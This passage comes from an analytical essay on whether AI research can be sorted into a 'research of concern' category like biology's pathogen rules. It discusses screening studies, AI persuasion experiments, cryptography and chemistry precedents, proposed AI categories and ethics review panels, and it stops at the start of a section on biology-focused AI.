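The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers (23.2%), including 114 (11.4%) on the nine research-of-concern criteria. These percentages apply only to papers that had passed the keyword search, not to bioRxiv as a whole. If the 11.4% held for all 2,361 of them, about 270 papers would meet the criteria, or 0.5% of the original 52,713. That percentage is roughly 25 times the share of projects that NIH once designated as research of concern. The two figures measure different things, because NIH's reviewers applied the full definition to projects, including the test of direct misuse, while the model looked for signs of worrying effects in abstracts.

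The model also seems to have defined those effects broadly. Its instructions included a worked example that gave a study 4 out of 5 for "altered host range". The study compared how H5N1 strains from a human, a cow and a mountain lion spread among hamsters, and its title describes comparing existing viruses, not altering them. A human reviewer might want to see that study, but it does not obviously belong in the category.

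Sharma and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on 500 random bioRxiv papers that had failed the keyword search. Its scores averaged 0.02 across the criteria, against 1.16 for the 1,000 screened papers, so it can distinguish pathogen research from other biology. But a second model's scores for the screened papers averaged only 0.19. GPT-4.1's agreement between its own runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Only eight criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and the names of several criteria differ between the table of these results and the list of definitions. Most importantly, no large group of human experts checked the flags, as the researchers acknowledge, so their 23.2% is best read as the share of papers that one model flagged for review.

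The study also cannot show how much danger a list of organisms misses, because its first step relied heavily on such a list. Horsepox, for example, was not among the keywords. The random sample of 500 papers is only a partial check, because it covered about 1% of the papers the search had excluded. If 100 of the excluded papers were worrying, a sample of that size would contain one of them on average.

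### If all research is dual use

Sam Weiss Evans argued for a wider view four years before the new policy, in his *Issues in Science and Technology* essay *When All Research Is Dual Use*. The essay opens with scientists at a drug company who had built software to predict whether molecules are toxic. When a security conference invited them to speak about misuse, they set the software to look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it produced 40,000 that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX. They had not thought of this misuse before, even though they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

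Evans blames the system more than the scientists for this. After the anthrax attacks, the government limited its concern to pathogens and to results that someone could directly misapply. These rigid limits left out combinations of AI and biology, and organisms modified to do harm other than cause disease. They also directed nearly all resources to research that officials already knew might be worrying. Evans concludes that new threats are most likely to appear where there is least scrutiny. He would treat all research as dual use and have scientists think about security throughout a project. He also wants training from high school onwards and a wider range of people on review panels.

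The missed cases support him on one point, since mousepox and horsepox both fell outside the boundary. But they don't show how much of the total risk lay there, and no one has counted. Even if much of it did, reviewers should not necessarily spread their attention evenly. In the earlier NIH figures, about 800 projects were on the list and 49,200 were off it. If each group contained ten dangerous projects, the list would miss half of them, but a reviewer would find one in every 80 listed projects and one in every 4,920 unlisted ones. The reviewer would therefore be about 60 times as likely to find a dangerous project in an hour spent on a listed project as in an hour spent on an unlisted one.

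This is the best reply to Evans, and he partly accepts it, since he expects lists to keep a "very limited, though still essential, utility". His proposals don't require abolishing them. A university can teach every biology student about misuse and still send anthrax experiments to a special committee. The July policy adopts his premise that everyone should look for risk, but it relies on certificates and penalties, though Evans wrote that he was not inviting more regulation and reporting.

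### What is left of the second premise

Officials built the kind of trigger that premise 2 describes, and it selected few projects. Its narrow boundary was a human choice, not one dictated by biology. The Fink committee chose to begin with microbes, and officials later chose 15 biological agents and toxins. When officials revised the rules in 2024, they again settled on a narrower version than one proposed the year before, as Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported. Each time, they accepted that the rules would miss some worrying work so that a busy laboratory could follow them.

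That weakens the contrast with AI. If biology's category was narrow because officials decided to leave things out, AI's breadth alone does not prevent someone from making a similar decision there. They would need to know what they were leaving out and accept the consequences. Biology's category left out horsepox, and by 2026 the government was no longer willing to accept such omissions. The drawback of its new category is that scientists must predict the social consequences of an experiment before they can apply for a grant.

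## What breadth of application does to a category

How much a list for AI would leave out depends on what "broad" means. People who call AI broad may mean any of four things, not all of which make a category harder to define.

### Four kinds of breadth

Breadth of application can mean the range of uses of a single model, which is wide for a large language model and narrow for a spam filter. It can also mean the range of sectors that adopt a technology. Banks, hospitals and schools all run spam filters, so the filter is narrow in its use but broad in its adoption. Conversely, a law firm might have a language model that no one else uses and apply it to fifty different legal tasks.

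People may also use "breadth" to mean the range of harms. Facial recognition only matches faces, but it can lead to a wrongful arrest, help a stalker find someone or help a government follow its critics. Or they may mean the range of expertise that reviewers need to judge a harm. A wider range of harms usually requires a wider range of expertise, but even a single harm can require several kinds of expert. To judge whether someone could poison a town by attacking the software of its water plant, reviewers would have to understand software, pumps and toxicology.

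While harmless uses can simply stay off a list, a committee can't ignore a kind of harm that none of its members understands.

### What economists mean by "general purpose"

In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) defined a general-purpose technology by three features. It is pervasive, meaning many sectors use it as an input. It has room for continued technical improvement. It also has "innovational complementarities", meaning that improvements in the technology make research more productive in the sectors that use it. Their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists the factory system, the internet and the discipline of chemical engineering.

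Pervasiveness is breadth of adoption, which the economists Jovanovic and Rousseau describe as spread to most sectors. Technical improvement concerns the speed of change, the subject of premise 4. Complementarity is partly related to the range of uses, because people in other sectors invent new uses as the technology improves. But the definition, which belongs to a theory of economic growth, does not cover harm or the expertise needed to judge it, so calling AI a general-purpose technology does little to support premise 3.

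The economists' term also differs from "general-purpose AI model". An electric motor only turns a shaft, but it does so in lifts, lathes and refrigerators. AI could be pervasive in the same way even if every model did a single job, and part of AI already is. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, inventoried more than 2,600 specialised AI models across scientific disciplines. It found that scientists use these models for predictions and classification within a field, and general language models for analysis, coding and preparing papers. A category limited to general-purpose models would leave out all the specialised ones.

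Complementarity makes AI research harder to review, because another inventor may build the dangerous application on the original research. Reviewers would then have to judge a project that nobody has proposed yet.

### What people do with AI models

In its January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) counted over 3,000 work tasks, with the ten most common making up 24% of the conversations it sampled. According to the website NeuronFeed, that share had fallen to 19% by February 2026, as newer users asked about a wider range of things. If the other 2,990 or so tasks in the January report had shared the remaining 76% equally, each would have accounted for about one conversation in 4,000, and a dangerous task could matter even if it were much rarer than that.

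For its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations into more than 30 categories by what they produced. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. It is often hard to tell a conversation's purpose from what it produced. Anthropic classed 42% of the conversations that produced a translation as work and 44% as personal. An official who knew only that a model had written an explanation could not tell whether it was about photosynthesis or picking locks.

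The mix of uses also varies between companies. Most of Claude's top work tasks involve coding, but programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Practical guidance made up 29%, and writing and seeking information made up 24% each.

Scientists use AI models in many subjects but mostly for a few activities. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists worked in seven fields, including biology, physics and mathematics, but reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages about science. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to IT之家's Chinese-language account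 of that study, *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions and writing and communication 32%. It also reports that computer scientists, mathematicians and statisticians used Claude more than their share of the world's researchers would suggest.

Labels like these would not help a reviewer much. Most theorems are harmless, but some widely used encryption is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers, and a mathematician who found one could expose many secrets. If a model helped write up that discovery, the session would carry the same labels, "mathematics" and "writing", as a session on the geometry of knots. A reviewer trained in number theory would see at once which session was dangerous, but one trained in virology might not.

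All of these figures come from AI companies' products, mostly from the companies' own studies, and software did most of the sorting. They are good evidence that the range of uses is wide, but almost no evidence of how dangerous those uses are. According to IT之家, Anthropic's system kept only labels for the field and task of each research session, not the hypotheses or experimental methods. That protects the scientists' privacy but omits the information a reviewer of dual-use research would most want.

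### An experiment on persuasion

Research on AI persuasion is very far from virology. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. Most of the team work at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a human or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers assigned these partners at random and did not tell participants which kind they had. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. Compared with that group, ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters,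 including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI models moved it by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and the best could win £1,000.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI model or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the model by 21 pence.

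The researchers gave written instructions to general-purpose models from four companies rather than training a special model. The models' advantage seems to come from producing a lot of relevant text quickly. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A developer would struggle to remove this ability, because summarising a report or answering a patient's questions requires it too.

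The models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted the participants again in September, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers, and a campaign might struggle to get ordinary voters to type messages for 15 minutes. The experiments are strong evidence that AI models can persuade people in text conversations, but much weaker evidence that they could swing an election.

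Hackenburg and colleagues asked people's opinions before and after a conversation, which is an ordinary method in social science and would not appear on a list of dangerous experiments. An ethics committee at Oxford and a research board at the institute approved the study. But the researchers released only 24 example transcripts and withheld the rest under an institute policy, partly because the transcripts contain personal data and partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their effect on opinion to train a more persuasive model.

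A reviewer can notice that second risk only if they know how developers train language models. The same review committee would also need someone who studies voters and can judge what such a model might do to an election. The Fink committee had a similar worry about the branches of biology, and the branches of AI research can have much less in common.

### Finding a few dangerous projects in a large pool

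The number of projects also matters, because even an accurate review gives mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 100,000 AI projects and 20 of them are dangerous. Reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag only 1% of the rest. The share of alarms that are correct is then

correct share = (c × D) ÷ (c × D + f × (N − D)),

where N is the number of projects reviewed, D the number of dangerous ones among them, c the share of these that reviewers catch, and f the share of harmless projects that they wrongly flag. The reviewers would catch 18 dangerous projects and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of their alarms would be correct.

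Now suppose a list, like biology's list of organisms, first narrows the pool to 500 projects. The result depends on how many of the dangerous projects the list includes.

| What reviewers examine | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 projects | 18 | about 1,000 | 1.8% | 2 |
| 500 listed projects, including all 20 dangerous ones | 18 | about 5 | 79% | 2 |
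| 500 listed projects, including 10 of the 20 | 9 | about 5 | 65% | 11 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in all three rows. With the complete list, the share of correct alarms rises from under 2% to 79% only because most harmless projects never reach the reviewers. To match that share without a list, they would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless project in 21,000. With the incomplete list, they would still find most of their alarms correct and might think the system was working well, because they would never see the ten unlisted projects.

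A second review can partly substitute for the list. If another group with the same accuracy independently examined the 1,018 or so flagged projects, it would confirm about 16 of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirm about ten others, so more than 60% of the final alarms would be correct. However, a thousand second reviews would be about 25 times the first-year workload of Stanford's panel. The second group might also repeat the first group's mistakes, especially if neither understood the subject.

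The formula does not include the range of a model's uses. Breadth of adoption matters because N increases as hospitals, banks and farms start AI projects. The range of harms and expertise matters because reviewers make more mistakes outside their own fields. If unfamiliar subjects raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, reviewing everything would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and only 0.6% of all alarms would be correct. The argument from breadth is therefore strongest when it concerns the number of projects and the difficulty of judging them, and a long list of AI's uses adds little to it.

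### Cryptography and other broad technologies

If breadth alone prevented people from defining a category, other broad technologies should have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI researchers look for methods in fields with more experience of dual use, such as computer security. Cryptography, a part of that field, is a good test because banks, hospitals, armies and criminals all use it, often with the same software.

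Governments nevertheless managed to define controlled encryption. For much of the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so companies sold foreign customers web browsers with weaker, 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try. Officials relaxed the rules around the end of the decade, but the American definition still includes key length, with wide exceptions for ordinary consumer products. There was also some oversight of research in the early 1980s, when American cryptographers could voluntarily send papers to the National Security Agency for comment before publication.

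These rules were possible because cryptography is widely used but has a fairly narrow function. A cipher conceals any kind of information, from medical records to ransom notes, and a cryptographer can assess its strength without knowing what it conceals. A language model has no comparable single measure of strength. It might be excellent at persuasion but poor at designing molecules, and an expert in one of those areas might not notice a danger in the other.

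The export rules also had a weakness, because key length distinguishes strong encryption from weak but not dangerous uses from harmless ones. A long key protects a bank's customers and a blackmailer equally well, so the rules restricted an enormous amount of legitimate trade to reach a small amount of crime and espionage. In AI, the category "all research on large language models" would be similarly broad. Two universities would usually agree on what belonged in it, but it would contain far too much to review.

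Chemistry is a better precedent for people who want a list. The National Science Board counts chemical engineering as a general-purpose technology, and its products are in almost everything people buy. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention includes lists of named chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can check. These lists work reasonably well despite the breadth of the chemical industry, because much of the danger lies in particular substances that people can identify and measure. The treaty's drafters did not rely on the lists alone, and also banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon.

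Governments set standards for wiring and appliances and punish people who use electrical devices to hurt someone, but they have generally not tried to sort research on electricity by its possible misuse. Some rules for AI likewise apply to particular uses instead of research. Electricity shows that a society can live with a very broad technology without a way to identify the dangerous research in advance. It is hardly an example of a failed category, though, since there was little demand for one.

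### Many uses, but perhaps few serious dangers

Someone who doubts premise 3 can accept all the usage data and still object that AI's many uses do not imply many kinds of serious danger. If the gravest dangers come from a few activities, such as attacking computer networks or making weapons, a short list could cover those activities.

Brundage and colleagues tried to survey the whole range of malicious uses of AI and needed only three headings: digital, physical and political security. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and deception. The biologists' list has seven effects, but each of the three headings covers much more than any one of those effects.

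One argument against limiting the category to weapons and other obvious catastrophes is that it would leave out small harms that AI can make large. Brundage and colleagues give the example of spear phishing, in which a criminal studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. The research takes skill and time, so criminals have had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones. A model that automates the research lets them send many convincing ones.

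It is hard to say when such a harm becomes serious. If a campaign held persuasive conversations with one voter in 20, and each changed the voter's opinion by the 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.1 points. That could matter in an extremely close vote, but it is not comparable to a pandemic. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would add to the effect, and they note that reach may matter more than persuasiveness. A reader could seldom tell from a research proposal how many people a future campaign might reach.

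The other reply is stronger. A short list of dangers names things that people do with AI, but an oversight system has to sort research projects, and the two are often only loosely connected. A project to build a program that breaks into computers would clearly belong on the list. So might some AI models built for biology, which are a narrower group. But researchers who make language models produce text faster and more cheaply might be thinking only about electricity bills, and a reviewer would have no reason to tick a box marked "mass manipulation". Yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that language models lost their advantage over coached debaters when the models had to write at human speed and length. Work on speed therefore probably did more to make AI persuasive than many projects explicitly about persuasion.

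Brundage and colleagues thought foundational AI research was inherently dual-use for this sort of reason, though they allowed that some specific research might deserve special caution. So the objection succeeds against premise 3 as usually stated. People can list AI's worst dangers despite its many uses, and for projects aimed at one of those dangers, a list could work much as it did in biology. But a list fails for research that improves general-purpose models, because the same improvement can contribute to several dangers and to thousands of harmless tasks.

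Officials could leave that general research out, much as biology's old rules left out discoveries that were many steps away from a weapon. If half of the 20 dangerous projects in the illustrative table were general, this decision would put AI in the third row, and reviewers would miss 11 of the 20. If only one were general, reviewers using a list of the other 19 would find about 17 and miss three. There is no reliable count of how AI's dangers divide between the two kinds of project, so nobody knows which result is closer to the truth.

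## Rewriting the research-of-concern categories for AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose treating research on powerful generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, as dual-use research of concern, even when the research is general. They rewrote biology's seven categories of such research to apply to AI.

One of their reasons is ease of access. They compare language models with synthetic biology after scientists published a registry of standard biological parts that amateurs could use to build biological systems at home. In 2023 a Stanford group produced a capable model, Alpaca, very cheaply, and other researchers soon cut the cost of adapting models further. Nuclear technology is a poorer comparison in their view, because uranium and plutonium are scarce and closely monitored. They also argue that a model's potential for misuse exists whether or not anyone has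 noticed it, so a survey of known harms will always be incomplete.

They answer the objection that pathogens exist in nature and AI models do not by pointing out that the airborne H5N1 strains did not exist in nature either until researchers made them. That is a fair reply, since being artificial does not make something less dangerous. The harder problem is that most of the categories have to be translated loosely, because a language model has no equivalent of a virus's hosts or their immunity.

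### The seven categories in translation

| Biology's category | Grinbaum and Adomaitis's version for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Makes a biological agent more harmful | Models can produce persuasive disinformation and deepfakes, or strengthen cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity | Models improve faster than countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Models behave in ways that people cannot predict, detect or reliably control |
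| Spreads more easily | Models can disguise malicious code or text, and produce toxic or mistaken language faster than people can control it |
| Changes the range of hosts | Low costs increase the range of people who can misuse a model |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | People come to rely on generated content and lose trust in sources of information |
| Creates a new biological agent or revives an extinct one | Models acquire unforeseen abilities that lead to new harms, or apply known harms in new ways |

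A category is useful for oversight only if it excludes some research. A category defined by the phrase "more harmful" excludes a program that forecasts the weather but very few programs that write text, because even a better grammar checker helps a fraudster whose mistakes used to give him away.

"Disrupts immunity" originally referred to experiments that might, for example, defeat a vaccine. In the AI version, the immunity consists of tools and habits that help people recognise machine-made or false content. Ordinary progress in text generation weakens these. If a team teaches a model to write natural Welsh, Welsh readers can no longer spot its output by the clumsy phrasing, so the team has weakened a countermeasure without considering it. The category might exclude work that improves a model's arithmetic but not its prose. The AI version has no exemption like the one in biology, which covered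 experiments with a clinical or agricultural justification, at least until 2024.

The "evades detection" category sensibly excludes research that makes models easier to understand. But developers seldom know in advance everything a large new model will be able to do, so the category includes most attempts to build one. Part of it concerns companies releasing models without enough protection against copying, which is a product decision and would not appear in a research proposal.

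The category "spreads more easily" comes closest to separating research of concern from other research. It clearly includes a program that rewrites malicious code so that security software misses it, and it excludes a program that translates recipes. But Grinbaum and Adomaitis also include the speed at which models generate text, which extends the category to all work on making models faster.

In biology, "range of hosts" refers to the species a virus can infect, but the AI translation refers to the people who could use a model to do harm. A cheaper model is available to more criminals, so this category would include nearly all work on efficiency. It would exclude research whose results only a very rich company could afford to use, which is odd because such companies build the most capable models.

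No single experiment makes a society dependent on AI, so a university would struggle to tell whether a proposal falls under "more susceptible". Anything that many people find useful might qualify. The last category, unforeseen abilities, describes what many AI researchers hope to find. It would exclude a project that only repeats earlier work.

Biology's categories describe what an experiment does to a biological agent, while most of the AI categories describe what language models do in general, so every project on language models qualifies. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this, concluding that research on language models and generative AI as a whole can count as research of concern. Their proposal has no equivalent of biology's list of organisms, which kept the seven effects from covering far too much research.

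Someone could write narrower categories, such as "research intended to remove watermarks from generated text." This category would cover few projects, and two reviewers would usually agree on which ones. But the people most likely to do this research design watermarks and want to know whether they survive an attack. Reviewers would still need a way to distinguish them from people who want to spread unmarked fakes, or would at least have to decide to review both.

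### A label with political value

Grinbaum and Adomaitis can answer the complaint that their category is too wide, because selecting projects is not its main purpose. The label would show that politicians recognise how much language models affect society, and it would start a discussion of the risks. It need not lead to bans or even binding rules, and they mention voluntary commitments as one possibility.

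Grinbaum and Adomaitis also want the label to help divide responsibility. When a chatbot causes harm, the people involved may include the programmers, whoever chose the training data, the manufacturer, a company that built a product on the model, and the user. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think that each should bear a limited share of the responsibility, and that researchers should not answer for everything their system might do.

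Both aims are reasonable, but neither requires research categories. A parliament can debate AI, or divide liability for a faulty chatbot, without deciding which experiments are of concern. The recommendations include standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour, checks on training data, and watermarks that users don't notice but anyone can detect with a little effort. They also include rules on shared responsibility, and restraint in filtering so that models don't write sterile prose. Most of these measures apply to models and their output, and a developer could carry out all of them without consulting the seven categories.

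A very wide label also has drawbacks, some of which the paper acknowledges. Strict rules could keep models off the internet and make it hard for less established teams to comply. The paper criticises biology's guidance for asking scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen kinds of damage, a test that working biologists could not easily apply. Computer scientists would probably find it at least as hard to apply the criterion "models improve faster than countermeasures".

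*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. In 57% of the papers, the researchers recognised that their work was dual-use. Of these papers, 52% offered at least general defensive advice, compared with 9% of the others. Only 15% of all the papers reported concrete countermeasures. The share was 23% where researchers recognised the dual-use problem and 4% where they did not, but with so few papers that difference could be due to chance. Since most researchers who recognised the danger still reported no specific step against it, a label that only raised awareness might not lead to many more precautions.

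### Four projects and three tests

In biology, a project also had to meet the definition of research of concern, which included tests of foreseeability, directness and scale. These tests might identify AI research of concern even if the categories can't. Four invented but realistic AI projects show how well the tests work.

| Project | Is the harm foreseeable? | Is the misuse direct? | Is the threat large enough? |
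|---|---|---|---|
| A method that halves the cost of training a language model | Only in general terms | No | Possibly very large |
| An experiment on how well AI models persuade people | Yes | Yes | Nobody knows |
| A test set that measures a model's hazardous knowledge | Yes | Depends on what "directly" means | Yes, if it helps someone make a weapon |
| A deepfake detector trained against a generator | Uncertain | Yes, if the team releases the generator | Serious for a victim, unclear for society |

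The cheaper training method does not meet the directness test, because someone who wanted to misuse it would still have to collect data, train a model, and find a harmful use for it. Biology's definition excludes basic discoveries for the same reason. Yet Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite this kind of work as a reason for concern, and it fits their version of "range of hosts". Their categories therefore include one of the most common types of AI research, which the original definition excludes. If cheap training turns out to matter more than any single attack tool, the directness test would exclude the most important of the four projects.

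The researchers in the persuasion experiment are trying to produce a persuasive model, so they can certainly anticipate one. A campaign could use their written instructions unchanged. The scale of the effect is harder to judge, because even after the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, nobody knows how much such a campaign would matter, and a reviewer would have only the proposal to judge from.

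The test set consists of questions about dangerous biology. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, a guide for people on its biosecurity course, explains that such a set can help developers find and limit dangerous abilities before they release a model. It could also help a malicious person choose the most useful model or show them how to extract harmful answers. That person could use the set exactly as published, so it meets the 2024 policy's criterion of misuse with little or no modification. But many steps remain between choosing a model and making a weapon, so the set probably doesn't qualify under the older sense of "directly". The two readings agree on an airborne virus, which is both ready to use and close to the harm, but reviewers of the test set would have to choose between them. The set's contents also matter, because questions from an undergraduate textbook add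 little to the risk, while an answer key full of unpublished laboratory tricks might add a lot.

The deepfake detector has a clearly good purpose, which is to recognise fake images or recordings of real people. One way to train it is alongside a generator that makes fakes for it to identify, with each adjusted according to its mistakes. The public gains a useful tool if the detector ends up ahead, but if the generator does, the team has built a source of fakes that its own detector misses. Reviewers would have to predict the outcome, and biologists had already complained about this kind of forecast. The 2024 standard of "non-trivial likelihood" would avoid the need for that prediction, but it would include almost every project of this type. Much of the risk also depends on whether the team publishes the generator, which it may not decide until the end of the project.

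The definition still has some use for AI. Software that searches for new nerve agents would easily meet the tests of foreseeability and directness, and probably the test of scale. The definition works best when research is aimed at a recognisable danger. In biology, however, the lists removed most projects before anyone applied the definition. If every generative AI project fits at least one rewritten category, the definition alone would have to determine which projects are of concern.

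### Definitions that rely on intent

Researchers have also tried to define dual use for AI without adapting biology's list. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on language technology in spring 2022. Only 48 of 256 participants completed the survey. Most of them were academics, and people interested in misuse were probably more likely to finish. Of the 48, 77% said that dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse.

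The most common precaution, which 23% reported, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. One respondent hoped that "niche tasks" would not generalise into anything harmful. Choosing tasks this way made sense when each program did one job, but it makes less sense when the method goes into a model that does thousands.

Kaffee and colleagues first offered respondents a definition covering any task that someone could intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose. A slight majority agreed with it, but most also found it too vague. The final version defines dual use as the malicious reuse of research products whose developers had no harmful intent. It excludes unintended harms, such as a translation program that reproduces stereotypes about men and women. It also excludes work whose main use is harmful, for which they give the example of software that predicts whether offenders will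 commit another crime.

This definition of "dual" is coherent, but it would be an awkward test for deciding what to review. It would exclude a program built purely to damage computers, because the program's main use is harmful, though reviewers would surely want to see that program first. The definition also depends on the intentions of people who have not yet seen the research. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, objects more generally that asking what researchers intended captures only a small part of where responsibility lies, because risks arise as research circulates and other people repurpose it.

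Kaffee and colleagues used the survey to draw up a checklist of eight questions. Four are about whether anything the researchers create "can" be used for surveillance, for military purposes, to oppress people or to manipulate them. For a language model, the answer to all four is yes. The other questions are about the work's intended use and the help, training and review the researchers received. Kaffee and colleagues call checklists a starting point for conversation, and four yeses may be fine for that purpose, but a funder could not use them to choose 100 proposals from 10,000.

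*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026), a later article in *Research Ethics*, defines the category even more broadly, as research that can benefit humanity but poses substantial potential risk. Because this definition has no test of directness, it would again include the cheaper training method.

### Review without a list

If nobody can write a good category, reviewers could read proposals and use their judgement. University ethics boards already do this, but only one of the four projects, the persuasion experiment, is certain to come before them. A US board would have to ignore the campaign that might copy the experiment's method, because the US rule bars boards from considering long-range effects. Bernstein and colleagues describe a Microsoft programme, established in 2013, that does consider effects on communities and societies, but they say such programmes are rare.

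Brenneis's proposal to give the job to ethics committees would therefore require American universities to change the rule or set up a separate process. Kolstoe (2021), in *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research*, thinks such committees can help identify research of concern but should never be the only gatekeepers. He thinks the responsibility belongs to wider structures that reflect a society's political aims.

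Conferences have gone further than most universities. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. In 2021 it issued ethics guidelines, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, as Nishi and colleagues recount. Funders had asked about impact for years, but Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues observe in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that funders' criteria usually emphasise public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

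Nishi and colleagues studied the ICLR conference, where the number of papers flagged for ethical concerns rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. This doesn't measure how often reviewers disagree about dual use, because the papers were chosen to cover different situations and the flags include fairness and privacy as well as misuse, but it suggests that experts working without a list notice different concerns. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. They also suggest an ethics submission before the full paper, while researchers can still change their methods.

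The amount of work may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because AI researchers already review one another's papers on a large scale. Papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026 received 185,194 public reviews, or nearly four each. But these reviews come late, and few of the researchers have any training in judging what a campaign or a criminal might do with a result.

### What Stanford's panel finds

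Stanford's Ethics and Society Review provides the best evidence on early review by people with the right expertise. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one who knows its field and one from a different discipline, and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals that raised the most concern. Early on, some researchers listed risks only to argue that they were unlikely, so the organisers began to require specific steps to reduce the risks. All 41 projects in the first year eventually gained the panel's support.

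By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to a submission that Stanford's institute for human-centred AI wrote with scholars from the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). Applicants for the institute's 2025 seed grants still had to attach a one-page statement for the panel.

In the submission's figures, deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects, second only to bias, at 80%. NIH's list-based procedure, in its early years, designated about one project in 5,000. The thresholds differ, because Stanford's staff recorded any misuse that the researchers or panel raised, however indirect or small in scale. Still, the 61% figure suggests that asking "could someone misuse this?" doesn't narrow the field much. The panel can use such a broad question because it has only a few dozen proposals a year and doesn't need to pick out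 the few most dangerous.

A review panel can ask questions that the rewritten categories omit. One team wanted to build models that interpret satellite images and other remote-sensing data for environmental work. The researchers admitted that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance, but said the project added little because those states could already collect the data they needed. The panel pointed out that this was an assumption and suggested finding out how people in each area are currently monitored. It then let the project proceed without requiring an answer. None of the seven AI categories covers how much a project adds to what a misuser can already do, which is arguably the most important thing to know about the project.

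Another team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the panel's form, the researchers realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panel encouraged them to do more. After consulting federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel, which began to develop its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. The form had helped them recognise the risk without naming any chemical or type of experiment, but it was less useful for deciding what to do next.

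### Research that no reviewer sees

Stanford's panel has influence because researchers must go through it to get funding, so it has no influence over companies that fund their own work. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also warn that rules in one country may not prevent misuse in another, and that some developers could work in secret.

Legislation could cover private companies, but European legislators chose to protect research. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also generally exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A company that sells a model it first built as an experiment loses the exemption. One good reason for protecting research is that the German and Austrian constitutions guarantee its freedom, which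 Grinbaum and Adomaitis regard as a permanent counterweight to arguments about risk.

Because of the exemption, the Act provides little review of projects at the stage when Stanford's panel reviews them. If a company uses its own money to invent a cheaper way to train language models, it has no grant to lose and usually no human subjects. It can also keep the method secret instead of submitting a paper, and then no university board, conference reviewer or faculty panel will read about it.

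## AI built for biology and chemistry as a narrower category

A funder that cannot review all research on generative AI could review only scientific AI with a clear route to a weapon. It would review a program that designs toxins but not one that writes advertisements. *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* (Undheim, 2024) set out to examine a far broader hypothesis, that most if not all AI development belongs under the rules for dual-use research of concern. Under the narrower approach, the reviewers would also understand the subject, since biologists and security specialists already review experiments on pathogens.

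### What the models take in and produce

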